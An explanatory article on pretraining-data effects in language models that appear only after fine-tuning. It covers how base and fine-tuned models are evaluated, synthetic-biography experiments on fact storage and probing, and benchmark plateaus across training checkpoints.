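# Effects of pretraining data that appear only after a language model is fine-tuned

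## What it means for an effect of pretraining data to be hidden

A large language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. In the first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns from trillions of tokens of web pages, scientific papers and code. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on far less data until it answers questions and follows instructions the way they want.

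Researchers usually measure the effect of pretraining text by training two models on different text and comparing their scores. The result can depend on whether they compare the models before or after fine-tuning. In several experiments, two models scored about the same at the end of pretraining but differently after identical fine-tuning. The models differed only in their pretraining text, so the text presumably caused the later difference.

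Hidden effects matter to anyone who has to choose training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of models whose data and intermediate versions are all public, states that the stages before fine-tuning used over 90% of the project's computing budget. That is too much computation to repeat for every candidate corpus. A developer may instead train a small model on each candidate and adopt the corpus whose model scores best. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) takes this procedure as its starting point. Because the small models are scored before fine-tuning, the developer can end up rejecting a corpus whose benefits appear only afterwards.

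### The stages of training

In pretraining, the model predicts each next token of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the actual next token more probable. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages.

Midtraining continues training with the same objective on a smaller, more selective body of text, and it strengthens particular abilities such as mathematics, coding or handling long documents. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) point out in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that the term has no standard definition. They define it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. Olmo 3 had 100 billion tokens of midtraining, under 2%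 of its pretraining, while the largest model in the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) had 1.9 trillion after 15.1 trillion of pretraining. Midtraining counts here as part of pretraining because the objective is the same, and "base model" means the model after both phases.

A base model continues text, which is different from answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta. Given a prompt about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model produces "George W. Bush" and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. The model contains the knowledge, but it does not tend to stop after giving the answer.

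Post-training is everything developers do to the weights after this point. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on prompts paired with good answers to teach it the form of an answer and the basics of following instructions. Preference optimisation, commonly done with direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers and shifts the model towards the better one in each pair. This mostly changes style and tone. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This improves performance on tasks where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and code. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used version, samples several answers to one prompt and favours those that score above the group's average.

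The stages of fine-tuning and their order vary. The Olmo 3 reasoning models went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in turn. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the developers first used reinforcement learning to train five copies, each in a different speciality, then merged the copies and finished with SFT. Work on reasoning with checkable answers often omits preference optimisation, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning. "The same fine-tuning" can therefore mean different things in different experiments, but both models in a comparison must get the same treatment.

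### How researchers test a base model, and why they change the test later

Reading a base model's replies is a poor way to grade it, for the reason that Lambert's example makes plain. Researchers look at probabilities instead. For a multiple-choice question they compute how probable the model makes each candidate answer as a continuation of the question, and they mark the model correct if the right answer comes out on top. Every additional token lowers the total, which puts long answers at a disadvantage, so a common correction divides by length:

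score of an answer = log P(answer | question) ÷ length of the answer

The question can take two main forms. In the cloze form, the model's input contains only the question, and the researcher scores the full text of each answer. In the lettered form, the input also lists the answers as A, B, C and D, and the researcher scores only the letters. The lettered form requires the model to connect each answer with its label, which small models often can't do. They may therefore score at chance on questions they could answer in the cloze form.

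Including a few solved examples in the prompt, typically five, also helps by showing the model what kind of continuation fits. Qian and colleagues compared hundreds of test set-ups on 26 small models, measuring how steadily scores rose during training, how far they exceeded chance, and how stable the ranking of models was. Set-ups with five examples beat set-ups with none in 70% of the paired comparisons.

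A third approach measures the model's loss on text kept out of training, instead of scoring answers as right or wrong. The loss is how improbable the model finds the tokens that actually occur. Ettinger and colleagues apply this idea to benchmark questions by dividing the negative log-probability of the correct answer by the answer's length in bytes. This figure can improve smoothly in small models whose accuracy is still at chance. However, loss and accuracy do not always move together. During midtraining of the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by about 28 points at one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and recovered by the next, with no corresponding jump in the training loss.

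After fine-tuning, a model can answer in its own words, and researchers generally test it that way. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday physical reasoning in more than 100 languages, scores base models by the probability they assign to each solution, but has instruction-tuned models write a reply of up to 2,048 tokens. Researchers also often give fine-tuned models different tasks, such as competition mathematics or repairing real software, on which a base model's score would be uninformative.

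A rise from 40 to 60 between the two stages may therefore be due as much to the new test as to the training. Comparing two models at the same stage on the same test avoids this problem, so a hidden effect is defined by gaps between models.

### Two gaps and the change between them

Call the two pretraining corpora A and B. Let A₀ and B₀ be the scores of the two base models on some test, and A₁ and B₁ the scores of the same two models after identical fine-tuning. The gap before fine-tuning and the gap after fine-tuning are:

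G₀ = A₀ − B₀

G₁ = A₁ − B₁

The change between them is:

L = G₁ − G₀ = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

The right-hand side shows that L is also how much more fine-tuning raised the score of model A than that of model B. An effect of pretraining data is latent when G₀ is close to zero, meaning smaller than the differences that chance alone would produce, and G₁ clearly is not. L then gives the size of the effect. The phrase "latent effects, activated only after SFT" comes from *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, September 2025), and *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2026) later used it for a mathematical model.

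As a hypothetical example, suppose corpus A contains a few billion tokens of worked chemistry problems and corpus B has ordinary web text in their place. The base models trained on A and B score 41.0 and 40.6 on a chemistry test, so G₀ is 0.4 points, and a developer would reasonably conclude that the problems were not worth including. After both models go through the same SFT, model A scores 58.0 and model B scores 51.0, so G₁ is 7.0 and L is 6.6. Fine-tuning raised model A's score by 17.0 points and model B's by 10.4, so the chemistry problems increased the gain from fine-tuning by 6.6 points.

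When the test changes between the stages, subtracting one gap from the other gives a number with no clear meaning, because six points on an easy multiple-choice test and six points on competition mathematics are different quantities. The gaps can still be compared on whether each differs from zero and which model it favours.

### Five patterns

L can also be nonzero when nothing was hidden, so the two gaps have to appear side by side. The figures in the table are again invented, and the fourth row repeats the chemistry example.

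| What happens to the effect | Gap before (G₀) | Gap after (G₁) | Change (L) | What the base scores alone suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It persists | +6.0 | +6.0 | 0 | A is better, correctly |
| It shrinks | +6.0 | +1.0 | −5.0 | A is much better, an overestimate |
| It grows | +2.5 | +8.0 | +5.5 | A is slightly better, an underestimate |
| It appears from near zero | +0.4 | +7.0 | +6.6 | The choice makes no difference |
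| It changes sign | −3.0 | +5.0 | +8.0 | B is better |

Developers who select data using base models assume that effects persist through fine-tuning. An effect should shrink if fine-tuning teaches both models something that only corpus A had taught before. In that case, the early advantage was real but stopped mattering. When an effect grows, a developer who relies on the base scores will underestimate it but still choose the right corpus.

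Only the last two patterns are hidden in the strict sense, because in both of them a developer can't tell from the base scores which corpus will end up ahead. An effect that appears from near zero is the latent effect defined above. A change of sign is arguably worse for the developer, because the base scores clearly favor the corpus that ends up behind. Whether an effect counts as growing or appearing depends on how precisely it is measured. With a larger test and more training runs, a G₀ of 0.4 might turn out to be a reliable small advantage, and the effect would move up one row.

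### Hidden from which test?

Both gaps depend on the test as well as on the pair of models. "No difference before fine-tuning" means only that there was no difference on the tests somebody ran. Another test of the same base models might have revealed one.

Qian and colleagues explain that accuracy is especially prone to hiding such effects because each question earns either no points or a full point. For example, two models might both give the same wrong answer a probability of 0.5, while model A gives the right answer 0.3 and model B gives it 0.1. Both score zero on that question, even though model A gives the right answer three times the probability that model B does. A little fine-tuning might be enough to make the right answer model A's most probable one.

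The form of the test can even reverse a comparison. Qian and colleagues used two reasonable set-ups to rank six small Norwegian models that differed only in their pretraining corpus. One set-up used cloze questions and accuracy, while the other used lettered questions and the probability of the correct answer. They also scaled and averaged the scores differently. The two rankings were largely opposite, with a rank correlation of −0.6, where −1 is a perfect reversal. MADLAD-400, a corpus of web text, came first under one set-up and last under the other. An experimenter who used the first set-up before fine-tuning and the second after it could report a change of sign that fine-tuning did not cause.

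In a midtraining experiment at the chip company NVIDIA, an effect of the training data could be missed both before and after fine-tuning, depending on the test. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) compared two copies of a 120-billion-parameter model, one of which was trained on 65 billion extra tokens, mostly of software-engineering data. The two base models scored within 1.2 points of each other on general benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, code and common sense. After an identical short SFT, the copy with the extra data scored 8.6 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, on average across five agent harnesses (the programs through which a model reads files and runs commands). In a sixth harness, OpenHands, the gap was 0.6 points, so a researcher who used only that harness would have found almost no effect on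 this benchmark at either stage. Each comparison rests on a single run, and one copy had seen more data in total, so the experiment was not a clean contrast between two corpora.

More specialised tests did show an effect of the data before any fine-tuning. On a smaller model in the same project, Singhal and colleagues ran LoCoDiff, which asks for the final state of a file given its edit history. The base model reconstructed no files exactly, but after 100 billion tokens of midtraining it reconstructed 21.5% of them. A developer who ran that test would probably not consider the effect hidden. However, scores of this kind did not track the results after SFT closely enough for the team to use them to choose its data.

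Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads, instead of its answers. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect whether the activations contain some piece of information. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tried this on six base models with true and false statements, some of which contained a negation. Probes could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model. Several base models did not use that information in their answers, and post-training corrected this. The result shows that a test of answers can miss information present in the model. It leaves open how a corpus affects the model, because Laubrock compared models before and after post-training and did not vary the pretraining data. Finding information with a probe also does not establish that the model will ever use it.

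Post-training can also hide information that probes can detect. Laubrock asked the same models whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes again separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers were poor before post-training and, on average, worse after it.

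## Facts a model has memorised but cannot be trained to answer

Laubrock's probes found information inside models that the models did not use in their answers. In an early controlled demonstration, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) traced a failure of this kind to the pretraining text in *Physics of Language Models*. Their models had all memorised the same facts. Whether fine-tuning could teach a model to answer questions about those facts depended on how varied the text stating them had been.

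Web text is poor material for studying this because a question about Abraham Lincoln's birthplace probably appears somewhere online next to its answer, and a model that gets it right may only have memorised the pair. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and city of work. They drew the attributes at random and independently, except that the employer determines the city of work. A program then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, picking each sentence from about 50 templates. One invented person, Anya Briar Forger, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and works for Meta in Menlo Park.

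Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained their main models, which were small (124 million parameters), from scratch on the biographies alone. They then fine-tuned each model on questions with answers, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", for half of the people. They tested it on the same kinds of question about the other half, counting only exact matches as correct. The pretraining data included the second half's biographies, but the fine-tuning data included no questions about them, so fine-tuning could teach the model the form of the questions but not the answers to the test.

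### One biography or five

In the basic version of the data, every person has one biography, and its six sentences always come in the same order. In the most varied version, every person has five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences. The facts and the amount of training are the same in both, so training covered Anya's single biography about 540 times, or each of her five biographies about 108 times.

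Both models memorised their text. Given a biography up to the point where an attribute begins, they predicted the attribute's tokens correctly well over 99% of the time. After fine-tuning, the model with five biographies per person answered 96.6% of the test questions correctly, and the model with one answered 9.7%. The models were nearly equal at recitation before fine-tuning but 86.9 points apart at answering questions after it. This fits the pattern of a latent effect, although the two comparisons use different tests.

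Even the 9.7% overstates what the weaker model could do. It scored 33% on birth dates, which always came directly after the name, and averaged about 5% on the other five attributes. Some of that 5% could be guesswork, since the employers are real companies and 13.7% of them have their headquarters in New York.

Allen-Zhu and Li tried several ways to fix this failure. They pretrained a version with 682 million parameters for 1,350 passes over the biographies, and it failed too. When they updated all the weights in fine-tuning, the model answered questions about the people in the fine-tuning set almost perfectly but answered almost no questions correctly about the others. Fine-tuning is unlikely to have failed mainly because it erased the biographies, since the failure persisted with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains only small additions to them.

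Moving the questions into pretraining did work. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a new model on all the biographies mixed with questions about half of the people, it answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had just one biography. The figure was 77.7% on a second set of biographies, which the language model Llama had written in a more natural style. The models first learned the facts from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies, which Allen-Zhu and Li compare to a pupil studying past exam papers. Questions made up 80% of the training mixture, a far larger share than in any ordinary corpus.

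### Where the model stores a birth city

To find out why the single-biography model failed, Allen-Zhu and Li probed the base models before fine-tuning. They fed a biography into a model, stopped just before an attribute, and trained a linear classifier on the last layer's activations there to predict one of the six attributes. The model stayed frozen except for a small adjustment to its input layer. They repeated this at all six stopping points to see how early in the text the classifier could predict each attribute.

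Anya's single biography begins with her name and birth date and continues, "She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ." In the model trained on only this biography of her, a probe placed before the birth date identifies the birth city correctly for only 5.9% of all people, compared with 2.5% for always guessing the most common city. One sentence later, directly before the city, the probe is right 100% of the time. The model has apparently learned that this name, followed by this date and this phrase, leads to Princeton. A question about Anya's birth city supplies the name but neither the date nor the phrase, and fine-tuning on questions about other people cannot supply them.

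In the five varied biographies, "Princeton" sometimes follows the birth date and sometimes the employer, and the phrasing differs each time. Only the name reliably predicts the city, so the model learns to predict the city from the name. A probe placed before the first attribute recovers the city 100% of the time. The name in a question is then enough for the model to retrieve the city, and fine-tuning only has to teach it which attribute the question is about.

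Partly varied text gave results in between:

| Biographies per person | Birth city readable before the first attribute | Questions answered after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed order | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| One, shuffled order | 19.2% | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 44.6% | 41% |
| One wording in five orders | 58.0% | 70% |
| Five wordings, shuffled | 100% | 96.6% |

Almost all of the 19.2% in the second row comes from the one in six shuffled biographies that give the birth city first, where the probe can use all the text leading up to it, so the row is not a real exception. A second type of probe avoids this problem by giving the model only a full name. Its accuracy closely followed the fine-tuned models' accuracy on questions.

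Varied text about some people also helped the model answer questions about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to a corpus in which the original people had one shuffled biography each. They fine-tuned on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them had not changed, and their attributes could now be recovered by probing the model at their names. With the Llama-written biographies, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Adding Wikipedia and book text instead of the celebrities did not have this effect, and celebrities whose biographies had a different format from the rest helped less. The model seems to learn a general way of storing facts about people, provided that this helps it predict enough of the corpus.

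This last result makes it harder to apply the main result to real models. A web corpus seldom repeats one fixed sentence hundreds of times, and alongside its text about obscure people it has varied text about famous ones, which should help as the celebrity data did. The experiment shows that a model can recite facts perfectly and still almost completely fail to learn to answer questions about them, but not how often this happens in models trained on trillions of tokens.

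The probes separated the two base models completely before fine-tuning began, so a developer who ran them would have known which corpus to choose. The difference between the models did not show up in recitation, which is close to what the pretraining loss measures.

### New facts in larger models

Models that have already been through ordinary pretraining still have this problem with new facts. *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (2024) reports that training the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on questions helped when done before training on new documents, but was ineffective when done afterwards. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) taught 10,000 invented biographies to existing models of 2.8 to 4 billion parameters. They trained some models on the biographies first and then on questions about some of the people,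 and others on a mixture of both. Both groups learned the biographies and the training questions, but the models trained on the mixture were over 38 points more accurate on questions about the remaining people.

Zhang and colleagues also corrected the account of where the facts are stored. Their probes predicted an attribute much more accurately from a name plus the words that indicate the attribute, such as "was involved in work as", than from the name alone. For a person's occupation, this short input gave 81.6% of the accuracy of the full preceding text in a Llama model trained on the mixture, but 47.8% in the model trained in two stages. A question contains just the name and the relation, which explains why it works on the first model and fails on the second.

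Varied training text can help a model use a fact even when none of the variants resemble the test questions. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on invented facts, for example that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked questions that required using the fact, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid with liquid nitrogen in it. A strict grade required the right conclusion, while a lenient one also accepted an answer that merely stated the fact. The lenient score was 26 to 28 points above the strict one after training on one repeated statement, but only 3 to 4 points above it after training on 24 varied examples. Some of those examples drew out consequences of the fact, as the test questions did. When the researchers left these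 out and varied only the prompts for stating the fact, the difference still fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points. Longer training on the repeated statement brought no consistent improvement.

A few paraphrases of each fact may be enough. In *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025), which fine-tuned a Llama model on facts about companies, accuracy rose with the number of paraphrases per fact and began to level off at about three. Allen-Zhu and Li had recommended that developers have a small model rewrite rare but important text before pretraining. Moonshot did something similar for the trillion-parameter model in the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), which was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens. According to *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025), the company rephrased factual text up to twice instead of repeating it, and scores on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, improved.

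All of this evidence comes from changing the text. Testing whether storage in the wrong place causes the failure requires moving the stored information without changing the text. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*. They fine-tuned six models on biomedical and academic facts, which the models recalled at least 97% of the time. On questions that chain two of the facts together, the models scored between 5% and 18%. Dai and colleagues then copied a model's internal representation of the entity in the question from one layer to another and let the model finish its computation. This added no information, yet it multiplied accuracy by 2.2 to 6.2. The gain is an upper limit, because they chose the best layers by checking which ones produced right answers. The experiment also concerns how deep in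 the network a fact is stored, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li studied which word it is attached to.

### Facts from ordinary pretraining

Mehri and Schütze (2026) ran the closest test on facts that real models learned from real text, in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They took a relation that a model already knew, such as the continent of a place, and replaced each answer with a random animal, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia became "zebra". They fine-tuned the model on some places, such as Paris, and asked about others, such as Munich. They never showed the model the rule, so it could only get Munich right by using what it already knew about which places share a continent.

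Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze had measured how well a linear probe could read the continent from the model's activations at the place name. They did the same for 70 relations in 11 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Within each model, the probe's accuracy on a relation correlated more strongly with success after fine-tuning (0.87 to 0.92) than the model's ability to state the original facts did (0.63 to 0.74). The probe remained a strong predictor after they controlled for that ability, the size of the relation and how often the places or other subjects occur in a large pretraining corpus. One would expect this if Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation carries over to real models. However, Mehri and Schütze did not vary the pretraining text, so their results don't show what made some relations easier to read than others.

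Large commercial models also store facts that they fail to produce when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it, which is nearly a recitation test. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of 2,150 facts. They could not reliably answer questions about 26–34% of them without step-by-step thinking, or about 11–12% with it. Both models had been through full post-training, which had not removed whatever made these facts hard to recall.

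These results only partly match the biography experiment. Rewording a question made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons, so these models are not tied to one phrasing as the single-biography model was. Rare facts were much harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro could directly recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-visited Wikipedia pages but only 63.3% of those from the least-visited. Rare facts presumably appear in fewer different wordings, which would explain the gap on Allen-Zhu and Li's account, but they also appear less often, and Calderon and colleagues could not separate the two effects.

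### Partly known facts are easier to teach

A model gets some facts right only occasionally, rather than reliably or never. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) tested whether fine-tuning works better on these facts. They used identifiers from medical and genetic catalogues, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia, a loss of coordination. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each identifier 50 times with random sampling and called the knowledge latent if at least one reply was correct. "Latent" here describes a fact in a single model, whereas a latent effect is a difference between two models.

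They then fine-tuned the model on 800 medical terms. Its usual answer was right for 2.8% of them before fine-tuning and 71.9% after 20 passes. Terms with latent knowledge took 2.9 passes to learn on average, and the rest took 11.4. Some of this difference arises because common terms are both better known and easier to learn. Even after they controlled for how often the terms and identifiers occur in medical papers and databases, a term with latent knowledge was about 2.7 times as likely as another to be learned at any given point.

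Latent knowledge also predicted which facts the model would get right without being taught them. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi fine-tuned the model on 400 genetic terms and tested it on 379 others it had got wrong before. Only 22 of these (5.8%) became correct at any point, and they were concentrated among the 40 or so terms with latent knowledge. The estimated advantage was about fourteenfold, but with so few cases the plausible range was four to 43. Fine-tuning also made the model wrong at least once on 24 of 43 genetic terms it had known at the start.

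The study used a model that had already been through post-training and did not compare pretraining corpora, so it is not a case of a latent effect. It does suggest that sampling 50 answers is an easy way to look for one, since this requires no access to a model's activations. However, the method will miss some facts. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases in which a model had perfect internal knowledge of an answer but was unlikely to produce it even once in repeated sampling.

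## Benchmark scores that stall before fine-tuning and rise after it

The biography experiments compared different ways of stating the same facts, but training on more text can also have effects that base scores don't show. Developers save checkpoints throughout a pretraining run, and each one includes all the training of those before it. Two checkpoints can therefore serve as models A and B, and the gap between their scores can be measured before and after fine-tuning. The extra text always comes with extra training steps, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

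*Amuro & Char* (Sun and Dredze, 2024), published at a workshop in 2025, was among the first papers to compare checkpoints this way. Sun and Dredze took eight checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one on several single tasks, with 6,000 examples per task, and separately on a general collection of instructions. They then compared the base and fine-tuned versions on 18 datasets.

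The tasks fell into two groups. On HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, the base model improved early in pretraining and then levelled off. Fine-tuning did not help, even at early checkpoints where the score was still poor. On other tasks, the base model made no progress from the first checkpoint to the last. These included MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and XSum (one-sentence news summaries). Fine-tuning raised the scores on these tasks, and it raised them much more at later checkpoints:

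| Checkpoint (training step) | Average gain on tasks the base model had learned | Average gain on tasks it had not |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +4.8 | +6.2 |
| 18,000 | +4.8 | +14.9 |
| 342,000 | +0.4 | +28.6 |
| 505,000 | +3.0 | +30.4 |
| 738,000 | +2.1 | +26.4 |
| Final | −0.5 | +29.0 |

Sun and Dredze remark that earlier checkpoints gained more from fine-tuning, but their figures show the opposite for most of the run. The figures also limit what the experiment can support. Nearly all of the hidden improvement came before step 342,000, less than halfway through pretraining, and after that the gain from fine-tuning fluctuated by a few points. Scores on the tasks that the base model could learn levelled off at about the same time, so a developer who watched HellaSwag could have judged reasonably well when further pretraining stopped helping on MNLI.

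More pretraining can also make a model worse after fine-tuning, even as its base scores rise. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that base scores in the same OLMo-1B run kept rising between 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of replies to instructions, and about 2% lower on several standard benchmarks. They did not see this decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), extra pretraining made little difference. After the same SFT, chat models built from later checkpoints won nearly half of their comparisons with one built from the final checkpoint.

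### Two plateaus in a 30-billion-parameter model

*No Second Run* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) reported stalled base scores in a much larger model, 801-30B-A3B. The team, at the Shanghai Innovation Institute and the company Xinxu AI, pretrained it on 11.8 trillion tokens. The model has about 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. The team could afford only one full run, so it had to judge from the checkpoints whether training was still worthwhile.

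The team fine-tuned copies of the checkpoints in a short standard run called Tiny-SFT. Its data has 6.33 billion tokens, with about 2 billion each of mathematics, science and code, and 0.33 billion of instruction following. The run includes no reinforcement learning. One pass over this data uses about 0.05% as many tokens as the pretraining run.

To validate Tiny-SFT, Cai and colleagues applied one pass of it to the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. The resulting model scored higher than Alibaba's fully post-trained version on 10 of 13 benchmarks. This is good evidence that a short run can bring out much of a base model's capability, but weak evidence that Tiny-SFT ranks checkpoints the way full post-training would. Testing that would require putting several checkpoints through both.

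The team scored the base checkpoints on 22 benchmarks and the fine-tuned ones on 13, so only the trends are comparable. Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, the base average went from 60.96 to 60.76, while the average after two passes of Tiny-SFT rose from 65.34 to 66.83. The second plateau lasted from 8.1 to 11.5 trillion tokens, and there the team used one pass:

| Training step | Base score | Score after Tiny-SFT |
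|---|---|---|
| 243,000 | 64.59 | 70.54 |
| 255,000 | 64.72 | 71.43 |
| 270,000 | 65.26 | 71.86 |
| 285,000 | 65.22 | 72.01 |
| 300,000 | 64.90 | 72.49 |
| 315,000 | 64.93 | 72.53 |
| 330,000 | 64.90 | 72.04 |
| 345,000 | 65.21 | 72.93 |

Cai and colleagues call this false stagnation. They fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between neighbours could be chance. The overall rise of 2.39 points in the fine-tuned score is less likely to be chance, because the score rose in six of the seven intervals. The base score also rose by 0.62 points over the whole plateau, but all of that rise came before step 270,000. From that step to the end of the plateau, the base score fell by 0.05 points and the score after Tiny-SFT rose by 1.07.

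Checkpoints also changed rank. Among the 13 checkpoints from the first 7 trillion tokens, step 159,000 had the best base score but came third after Tiny-SFT, while step 210,000 rose from sixth to first. The rank correlation (1 would mean the same order) between base scores and scores after Tiny-SFT was 0.796 for these checkpoints and 0.438 for ten later ones.

Even the higher figure overstates how useful the base scores were, because it depends heavily on early checkpoints that were clearly weaker on both measures. Among the six checkpoints on the first plateau, the correlation is about −0.55. Six checkpoints are too few to establish a real reversal, but the base scores were evidently no use for choosing among them. The order in which the team saved the checkpoints predicted the scores after Tiny-SFT much better, with a rank correlation of about 0.96 in both groups. Always picking the latest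 checkpoint would therefore have worked better than picking the one with the highest base score.

### Was the gain absent, or did the tests miss it?

Identical fine-tuning gave better results from later checkpoints, so something in their weights must have been different. This result does not show whether a better test of the base models would have found the difference.

A floor effect explains part of the OLMo-1B result. The final base model scored 0% on MNLI when it had to write out its answers. When Sun and Dredze instead compared the probabilities of the three possible labels, it scored 32.7%, about the same as guessing. After fine-tuning, it scored about 79% by either method. Comparing probabilities raised the base model's score above zero but revealed no ability at the task, and a score at chance doesn't show how close a model is to learning a task.

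Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied this floor in checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They described the score on a task as a function of the pretraining loss:

score = B + A × max(E − loss, 0)

Here B is the floor score, E is the loss at which the score begins to rise, and A is how steeply it rises. Fine-tuning on the task increased E, so weaker checkpoints scored above the floor. More fine-tuning data increased E further.

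This is enough to produce a latent effect. Suppose B is 25, A is 100, and fine-tuning moves E from 1.90 to 2.10. Two checkpoints with losses of 2.05 and 1.95 both score 25 before fine-tuning, because both losses are above 1.90. Afterwards they score 30 and 40, so the benchmark now shows a difference that was previously visible only in the loss.

Coarse accuracy scores do not explain every flat curve. Snell and colleagues still found a long flat stretch followed by a rise when they scored the probability that models assigned to the correct answer on CommonsenseQA and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

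Answer format also affects scores, and the best format can change during a training run. *OLMoE* (2024) reports that its model, which has 7 billion parameters in total, began to improve on lettered MMLU questions only at around 1 trillion tokens. In stronger models, the cloze form can instead understate ability. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) measured 79.3% for Llama3-8B on lettered science questions from ARC-Challenge, while an earlier leaderboard had reported 60.2% in the cloze form.

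*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) reports scores for several small models on a version of MMLU answered by letter, before and after their developers' own post-training. Llama 3.2 1B rose from 31.2 to 45.6, and Gemma 3 1B rose from 23.0, slightly below chance, to 39.8. Three models that already scored above 40 lost a little. One of them, a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, went from 11.4 points ahead of Llama to 4.4 behind. The comparison is not controlled, because the developers used different post-training, but the results are what one would expect if fine-tuning mainly taught the weaker models to answer with a letter.

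Floor effects and lettered answers are less convincing explanations for the plateaus in 801-30B-A3B, whose base averages were above 60. Cai and colleagues also recommend testing a base model in every available format and keeping the best score. The choice of benchmarks probably matters more. Seven of the 22 base benchmarks test common sense or simple factual knowledge, and a strong model has little room left to improve on the easiest of them. The 13 benchmarks used after SFT include competition mathematics and programming, where the model can write a very long solution. Six benchmarks appear in both sets, and scores on those six alone would help show whether fine-tuning revealed a hidden gain or the team had switched to tests that could still detect improvement. However, the published checkpoint scores are averages over each whole set.

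The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, may also explain the pattern. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pretraining, which improves the model. *EvoLM* (2025) found that checkpoints taken 20 and 40 billion tokens into a longer run scored worse than models that had completed a full training schedule on the same number of tokens. Cai and colleagues kept the learning rate constant through both plateaus, so all their base scores there came from models that had not yet had this improvement. If Tiny-SFT ended with a low learning rate, as fine-tuning usually does, it may have supplied some of that improvement. Researchers could check this by lowering the learning rate on each checkpoint before testing the base model.

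### What a developer would have got wrong

A developer who stopped at the start of the first plateau would have used about 7.7 trillion fewer tokens, saving roughly two thirds of the run. But after Tiny-SFT, that checkpoint scored 65.34, compared with 72.93 for step 345,000. Only 1.49 points of that difference built up during the plateau. A developer who finished the run but kept the checkpoint with the best base score would have chosen step 270,000 over step 345,000 and lost 1.07 points, a modest loss they would not have known about.

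Still, a developer who took the flat scores as a sign to change something would have been right. At 7 trillion tokens, Cai and colleagues cut web text from 48% of the data mixture to 23% and added more papers, books and questions with answers. By step 225,000, half a trillion tokens later, the base score had risen by 3.29 points. The score after Tiny-SFT had risen by 2.79 points, even with one pass instead of two, which was nearly twice its gain over the previous 2.9 trillion tokens. The team also adjusted how the model encodes word positions, so the new data may not account for all of the improvement.

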